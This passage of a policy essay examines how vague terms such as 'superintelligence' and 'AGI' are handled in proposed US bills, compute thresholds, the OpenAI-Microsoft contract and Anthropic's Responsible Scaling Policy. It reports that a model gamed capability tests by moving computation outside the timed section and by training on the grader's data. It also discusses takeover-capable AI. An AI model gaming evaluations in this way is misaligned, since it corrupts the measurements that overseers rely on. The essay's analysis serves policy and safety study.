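Other parts of the bill should help it withstand a vagueness challenge. The prison terms are for people who violate it recklessly, according to Tom's Guide, and recklessness in criminal law usually means knowingly ignoring a substantial risk. A developer who had no reason to expect a superintelligence would probably avoid prison. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court accepted that a requirement about the defendant's state of mind can make up for some vagueness, and noted that businesses can sometimes ask an official what a rule means before they act. The Sanders-Casar bill would require developers to consult officials. They would have to submit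 plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A company would then know whether it could release its system, even if the bill's definition was unclear.

The bill's weakest part may be its ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include a system's capacity to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Any chatbot can write a convincing lie, and Ganglani points out that software that automatically adjusts the settings of a training run is already a weak form of self-improvement. If courts read these phrases literally, prosecutors could choose almost any AI company to charge, and preventing that kind of arbitrary choice is one of the main purposes of the vagueness doctrine. Casar, a sponsor of the bill,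 told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, but his statement does not bind prosecutors.

The sponsors defend the severe penalties by comparing them with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is a fair defence of 20 years in prison if superintelligence is as dangerous as they think. It is a weaker defence of the bill's wording, because American nuclear law names materials that a physicist can test for, such as plutonium and enriched uranium. Casar also argues that no other industry decides for itself how much risk to impose on the public. That is a good reason to have a regulator, but a regulator could write narrower rules than the bill does.

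Some people inside AI companies support the ban anyway, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who does so because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

The vagueness doctrine is unlikely to invalidate the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because the bill's fines depend on a count of operations. British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, however vague it is. They can interpret its words narrowly, or declare that it violates the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires people to be able to foresee what is criminal. But they tolerate considerable vagueness. In 2004 the Court of Appeal upheld the offence of gross negligence manslaughter, under which a jury decides whether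 a defendant's negligence was bad enough to be a crime. A provision that relies on an expert's judgement about a "material" improvement might well be upheld too.

### Counting operations

Legislators who want a sharp line usually choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs while training a model. For a standard language model, engineers estimate it as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

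where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model and $D$ is the number of word fragments in its training data. A model with a trillion such values, trained on 17 trillion fragments, takes about $10^{26}$ operations. If 100,000 chips each perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, training lasts about 29 days. The developer can do this calculation before she switches anything on, so she knows in advance whether the law applies to her.

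| | Operations | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Safety tests, incident reports | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Safety disclosures, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | $10^{26}$ | Federal testing | Not law |

In California, the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law bans a model for crossing the line.

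The figure of $10^{26}$ comes from an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. It was higher than the training compute of any model known at the time, so the order's reporting rules would apply only to the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California legislation kept the figure. The EU's lower figure covered GPT-4, which outside researchers estimated had taken about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. Both figures are round numbers in roughly the right place, like a drinking age of 21, and nobody had found that AI becomes dangerous at either one.

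Unlike a birthday, training compute steadily becomes a worse proxy. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continues, the operations needed after $t$ months to match a model that first took $10^{26}$ are

$$C(t) = 10^{26} \times 2^{-t/8}$$

The compute needed to match a model that took $10^{26}$ operations when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill falls to $10^{25}$ operations after about 27 months. A developer could therefore match that model in December 2027 with no duty to submit to testing. This estimate is rough, since the researchers' range of 5 to 14 months for each halving means the tenfold reduction would take between 17 and 47 months.

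Developers can also make a small model more capable by training it on the answers of a large one, or by letting it work longer on each question after training. Narrow systems may never come near the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. AlphaFold is superhuman at its one task, but training it took less than a thousandth of that amount.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California made this objection in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill that used the same figure. He warned that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered, and that the bill would give people a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the $10^{26}$ threshold. A mistake in the threshold matters less in SB 53, because it mostly requires companies to publish and report information, while the earlier bill would have made them liable for serious harm.

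The proxy will also become too broad as chips get cheaper, because more companies will train models above the threshold, including some that are well behind the best and not very dangerous.

Some laws make it easier than others to change the threshold. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, and it can apply the same duties to a model below it if the model is capable enough. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that the model doesn't pose the risks the law covers. In California, a state agency will recommend changes every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to enact them. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution. The Secretary would also plan for improvements in efficiency, so the bill's drafters foresaw the need for updates,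 but they gave no one the power to make them quickly.

Even a count of operations has borderline cases. A company may abandon one training run and reuse part of the result in another, or use more compute to generate practice problems than to train on them. The California law settles one such question by counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. But these cases affect few models, and accounting rules could resolve most of them.

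### When to lift a ban

The conditions for lifting a ban can also be vague. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

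The Statement describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is much stricter than Sanders and Casar's "exceeds" and "most domains", so the signatories are asking to ban fewer systems.

Both conditions for lifting the ban are vague. If 70 percent of AI researchers thought superintelligence would be safe and 55 percent of the public wanted it, reasonable people could disagree about whether either condition was met. They could also disagree about whether to ask AI researchers, who know the technology but may own shares in AI companies, or scientists in general.

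Vagueness about consensus is less unfair than vagueness in the definition of a crime, because developers don't risk punishment for misjudging whether a consensus exists. The prohibition stays in place until the government lifts it. But whoever makes that decision can interpret the word to suit their own views. An opponent of superintelligence could keep asking for a broader consensus, and a government that wanted superintelligence could appoint a friendly panel and announce that a consensus existed. A legislature could limit this by naming a survey and a required percentage in advance, although companies would then have a reason to influence the people who answer it.

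The Sanders-Casar ban is permanent, so it needs no such conditions, though a later Congress could repeal it. Sanders's earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (March 2026), cites the Statement and would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law. That law would have to protect people's health, privacy and civil rights from harmful AI products. Lawyers could argue for years about whether it did, though anyone could check whether it had passed.

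## How much precision does each use of the term need?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that a word needs to be made more precise only when it is too inexact for its purpose. People use "superintelligence" for at least five purposes, which differ in which borderline cases someone has to settle and who should settle them.

In conversation, people can usually leave all of them open. Two friends who wonder whether a superintelligence could cure cancer don't need to know whether system 750 in the row of 1,001 counts as one. If one of them calls Claude Fable 5.2 "nearly superintelligent", the other can ask what it is nearly able to do, and they can continue the conversation without the word.

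A research team needs a little more precision. For example, a team planning how to supervise AI whose work people can't check has to decide whether its project covers a system that far outdoes mathematicians but writes proofs a computer can verify. The team can settle this for itself, because another team can choose differently without harming anyone, and both can change their minds later.

Anyone who warns the public about superintelligence should make clear what kind of machine they mean, because readers can't ask them. "Superintelligence could kill everyone" might be about a machine slightly better than the best human at each task, or about one that could defeat all of humanity at once. Many people would believe the warning about the second machine but doubt it about the first. The warning doesn't need to include an exact cut-off for either.

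Before they sign, the parties to a contract have to settle every case they can foresee that would change who owes money to whom. They also need a judge for the cases they didn't foresee, since one of them will usually gain from a strained reading.

A trigger for action needs the most precision, because somebody has to either stop a training run or let it continue. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in late November 2026 Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up. Each step would need its own threshold, and somebody would have to decide whether each borderline system had crossed it. AI companies are poor judges of these cases, because they bear the losses from a halt while everybody shares the danger of continuing.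 Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics alone can't settle what makes an AI system safe, and that the people it affects should help to set the criteria.

### Carnap's four tests

Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. He advised starting with examples and informal explanations to show which use of the old concept needs sharpening. He then judged the replacement by four tests.

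- **Similarity:** it should preserve many of the old concept's intended uses, though considerable differences are fine. "Fish" once covered whales, and biologists took them out because the narrower concept was more useful.
- **Exactness:** its rules of use should be clear, if possible as part of a larger system of exact concepts.
- **Fruitfulness:** it should help people state general laws or connect the subject to established theories.
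- **Simplicity:** it should be as simple as the other three tests allow.

Science has often moved from classifying ("warm") to comparing ("warmer than") and then to measuring ("25 degrees"). Carnap noted that some psychological concepts may have no adequate numerical replacement. Intelligence could be one of them, in which case "more capable than last year's system at these tasks" may be more useful than a score.

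The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Someone who asks whether superintelligence would be dangerous, and gets an answer about systems that win 750 tasks out of 1,000, could fairly make the same objection. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise only from the imprecision of ordinary language and disappear when stated clearly. His reply suits the question "Which system in the row is the first superintelligence?" better than the question about danger, which remains after everyone has agreed on the definitions.

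Brun (2016) adds that explication serves theories, and distinguishes it from making a word more exact for purely practical reasons. A drinking age of 21 contributes nothing to a theory of maturity, but bartenders can apply it. A contract or safety rule can likewise use a definition that would not be useful in science.

### Replacing the word

Toner's case for retiring "AGI" depends on how close AI has come to it. In the early 2000s, people used the term to contrast an imagined general system with programs that could only recognise zip codes or detect card fraud. Toner compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud, whose exact shape didn't matter while real systems were so far from it. AI has since become very good at some things while remaining poor at others, so the best systems now meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of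 a preschooler to that of a PhD graduate, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Toner thinks the term may have stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general but below human level in most ways.

People often use "AGI" to predict that everything will change once it arrives. Toner would rather they named the development that they expect to cause the change, and she offers four milestones:

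- fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive and permanent job losses
- self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people for its energy or chips and could therefore dispense with them
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it.

AI could reach any one of these long before the others, and someone worried about jobs can watch for adaptability and ignore consciousness. For people who expect a radical transformation, Toner also suggests vivid events that nobody would need a panel of experts to notice, such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year.

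She keeps "superintelligence" for now, but some people who write about AI risk want to replace it too, because others have started to apply it to systems that are superb at some coding tasks but drift off task on longer ones. They call the machine they fear most "overwhelming superintelligence", meaning AI that is vastly smarter than humanity as a whole, not just any one person, and could out-plan everyone combined. They made the name clumsy on purpose so that few people would want to use it for anything else.

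For warning people, "overwhelming superintelligence" passes Carnap's test of similarity. It covers the machines that could defeat humanity and leaves out a system that is slightly better than the best specialist at everything, much as biologists left whales out of "fish". The term is also simple, and it is fairly fruitful because some conclusions hold for an overwhelming system but not for a weaker one. For example, guards around an overwhelming system's off switch would probably fail. But if "overwhelming" just means "able to defeat humanity", the warning that such a machine could defeat humanity is true by definition, and the only difficult question is whether anybody will build one.

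The proposal does badly on exactness. "Vastly smarter" is as vague as "greatly exceeds", and nobody can test a machine against eight billion people. Carnap considered greater precision the one essential requirement, so he wouldn't have counted this as an explication. But with the new name, readers can tell which of two very different machines the speaker means, and that matters more in a public warning than a cut-off does.

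Whether an AI can overwhelm people also depends on their defences, so the same AI might count as superintelligent only where defences are weak. Some writers therefore prefer the term "takeover-capable AI", which refers to the danger without making a claim about intelligence. That term also has borderline cases, such as an AI with a one in ten chance of taking over, or one that could do so only if somebody gave it a robot factory.

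A common reply to these proposals is that the new terms will become vague too. Toner recalls that after ChatGPT appeared, people kept the term "artificial general intelligence" and added "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which supposedly meant something completely different. One reader of her essay has already seen misleading definitions of "superintelligence" spread and doubts that the term will stay useful. President Trump's order, which applied the term to ordinary software, supports that doubt.

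The reply is right, but it doesn't justify keeping a word that has already failed. "AGI" was useful for about 20 years before real systems became borderline cases, and a replacement that stayed useful for five years might be worth learning. Toner's first milestone has already been tried in practice, because Anthropic uses something close to it as a threshold in its safety policy.

### Conclusions that hold on every cut-off

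People can leave a word vague and still act on it when their conclusion holds on every admissible way of making the word precise. Supervaluationists define truth itself by this test, but the test works as a practical rule whichever theory of vagueness is right.

Suppose the best AI system wins 500 of the 1,000 tasks today and the record rises by 100 a year. Of the three cut-offs used earlier, the record will reach 600 wins in one year, 750 in two and a half years and 900 in four years. A government that wants to be ready before superintelligence arrives is considering a testing institute, which would take six months to set up, and an international treaty, which would take three years.

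| Plan | Cut-off 600 (1 year away) | Cut-off 750 (2.5 years) | Cut-off 900 (4 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute, 6 months | In time | In time | In time |
| Treaty, 3 years | Too late | Too late | In time |

The institute passes the test, so ministers can start work on it without defining superintelligence. The treaty fails because a minister who says there is enough time to negotiate one is relying on the strong cut-off. She has to defend that choice, perhaps by arguing that systems with fewer than 900 wins don't call for a treaty. Otherwise she needs a faster measure for the period before the treaty is in place.

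The test also makes higher-order vagueness less of a problem. The institute would be ready in time for any cut-off above 550, so ministers don't need to work out whether 580 is admissible. They should still repeat the test with other task lists.

Passing the test removes only the doubt about what the word means. If the record rose by 250 tasks a year, the best system would reach 600 wins in less than five months and the institute would open too late. That would happen because ministers had misjudged the speed of progress, an error that no definition could have prevented.

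### When one mistake costs more than the other

If a policy fails the robustness test, somebody has to draw a line, and the costs of the two possible mistakes can help to place it. Suppose that halting a harmless system costs 1 unit and letting a dangerous one through costs 20. If the chance that a system is dangerous is $p$, halting has an expected cost of $1-p$ and continuing has an expected cost of $20p$. Halting is cheaper if

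$$20p > 1 - p, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{1}{21} \approx 4.8\%$$

In an invented example, the chance of danger rises from 2 percent to 90 percent across the borderline region.

| Tasks won | Chance of danger | Expected cost of continuing | Expected cost of halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| 650 | 5% | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 700 | 15% | 3.0 | 0.85 |
| 750 | 40% | 8.0 | 0.60 |
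| 900 | 90% | 18.0 | 0.10 |

The line belongs at about 650, near the early edge of the region, even though this means accepting many false alarms. Of 20 systems with 650 wins, 19 would on average be harmless, so halting all 20 would waste 19 units to save 20. People may also start to ignore the rule if false alarms are frequent, and a government that expects this should count it as part of the harm of a needless halt.

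Where the government should draw the line depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a missed danger were only three times as bad as a needless halt, the government should wait until the chance of danger passed 25 percent, which happens somewhere between 700 and 750 wins. Two people who draw the line in different places may therefore mean the same thing by "superintelligence" but disagree about how much harm a delay would do, for instance by making new medicines arrive later.

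It also matters who decides, because the decision-maker may not bear all the costs. Suppose a company bears the whole cost of a halt but only a tenth of the damage from a dangerous system. A missed danger then costs the company 2 units instead of 20, so it would carry on until the chance of danger reached one in three, even if it agreed with the government about every probability in the table.

### A contract that depended on AGI

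For several years, a lot of money depended on the meaning of "AGI". Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and their contract, which became public as a trial exhibit, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved this.

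In OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly", "most" and "economically valuable" all have borderline cases, and for years only OpenAI could decide those cases. Fortune (2025) notes that Microsoft reportedly worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early. A declaration could have helped OpenAI end or change Microsoft's rights, so OpenAI had a stake in the decision.

The companies also tried defining AGI with a dollar figure. Willison quotes a December 2024 report in The Information that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total.

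Profit can be measured precisely, but it is a poor proxy for AGI. A company with a billion users might earn $100 billion from advertisements in a mediocre chatbot, and a brilliant system would earn nothing if its owner gave it away. The reported test was also less precise than it looked, because it concerned the ability to generate profits, which somebody would have had to estimate. If it had counted only actual profits, OpenAI could have reached the figure sooner by spending less on research, without improving its AI.

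In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to have an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI, though the announcement did not name the panel's members or its tests (OpenAI, 2025). This was an improvement because neither company could settle the matter alone. The agreement also made the verdict less important, since Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if OpenAI achieved AGI. But OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would still end when the panel verified AGI, so OpenAI kept a reason to declare it early.

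OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause from their agreement six months later, The Decoder reports. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published in April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

A date was probably the right choice for a commercial contract. Both companies wanted to know what they would owe and own, and a date settles that without any theory of intelligence. But the contract no longer serves the original clause's purpose, since Microsoft will keep its licence for another three years if OpenAI builds AGI in 2029. Lawmakers who fear superintelligence can't use a date instead of a definition, because the danger depends on what somebody builds.

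### Anthropic's staff as judges

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. In March 2025, according to the policy's changelog, Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels. A model reaches the first if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the second if it can cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

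At first Anthropic could rely partly on tests with exact scores, but the models became too capable for them. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every automated research task, according to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's findings. Under a rule with a fixed pass mark on those tasks, the model would have crossed the threshold. Yet in September Anthropic judged a later model, Mythos 5.1, to be well below its human researchers and engineers.

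The model could also game the exact scores. When asked to make a training program run faster, it found a function that ran outside the timed part and moved all the computation there, so almost none of it was timed. In a forecasting task, it found the data that the grader would use and trained on them. Anthropic noticed and threw out those results, but this required people who understood what the tests were meant to measure.

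Because most of its tests were too easy, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 for its February 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey in detail. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50 percent.

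That option was far too coarse. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have ticked "unlikely", even though a 5 percent chance would have been enough to act on with the costs in the earlier example. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 percent or letting people enter any figure.

Five of the 16 gave a more worrying answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. It told METR that some had been thinking of an easier or different threshold and that others had changed their minds on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its report. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these employees hard. Still, Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk, which could bias the result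 toward less risk. The heading above the key question also referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but for different reasons. METR's own tests suggested this, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. The arrangement worked well in that an outside group saw the questions, found the faults and published them, and Anthropic didn't use its power to veto the publication.

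METR also thought the threshold was in the wrong place. "Fully" is a strict word, like "empty", so an AI that ran every experiment and analysed every result wouldn't have fully automated research if people still chose the direction. Such a system could still speed up AI progress enormously. Toner's milestone has the same weakness. It is precise if read strictly, but dangerous systems may arrive before any AI meets it.

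The commentator Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release that model but that its process was "breaking down". Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy soon afterwards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complained that this broke promises people had relied on, and he described flexibility as the new version's basic design principle. However, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a summary of the new version, gives a numerical threshold for automated AI research, which is compressing two years of progress into one.

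By November 2026 Anthropic was very close to that number. After examining the company's data for 11 weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Days later Anthropic decided that its new model, Mythos 5.2, didn't trigger the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) objects to that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and says such judgements are ultimately "a function of vibes". He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

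Staff estimates were even less useful here. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For instance, if AI made half of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the company's work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

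Giving the threshold a number didn't prevent the dispute, because people can measure the acceleration in several ways. Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model had put it at 1.7, and METR got a higher figure by including models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. A company that wanted to stay under 2 could choose models and a baseline that lower the figure. These reports contain no sign that Anthropic did this, but outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as necessary to avoid giving other developers a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised that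 Anthropic would publish its own account of where it stands under the policy.

It is also unclear whether the threshold should count all of the acceleration or only the part that AI caused. METR attributed about 80 percent of it to AI, and counting only that part would reduce 1.9 to roughly 1.7. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is a little under 40 percent if all of the acceleration counts and a little under 20 percent if only AI's part does, both far above 5 percent. Anthropic would therefore have reason to adopt the stricter safeguards on either reading, as long as missing the threshold is at least five times as bad as a false alarm.
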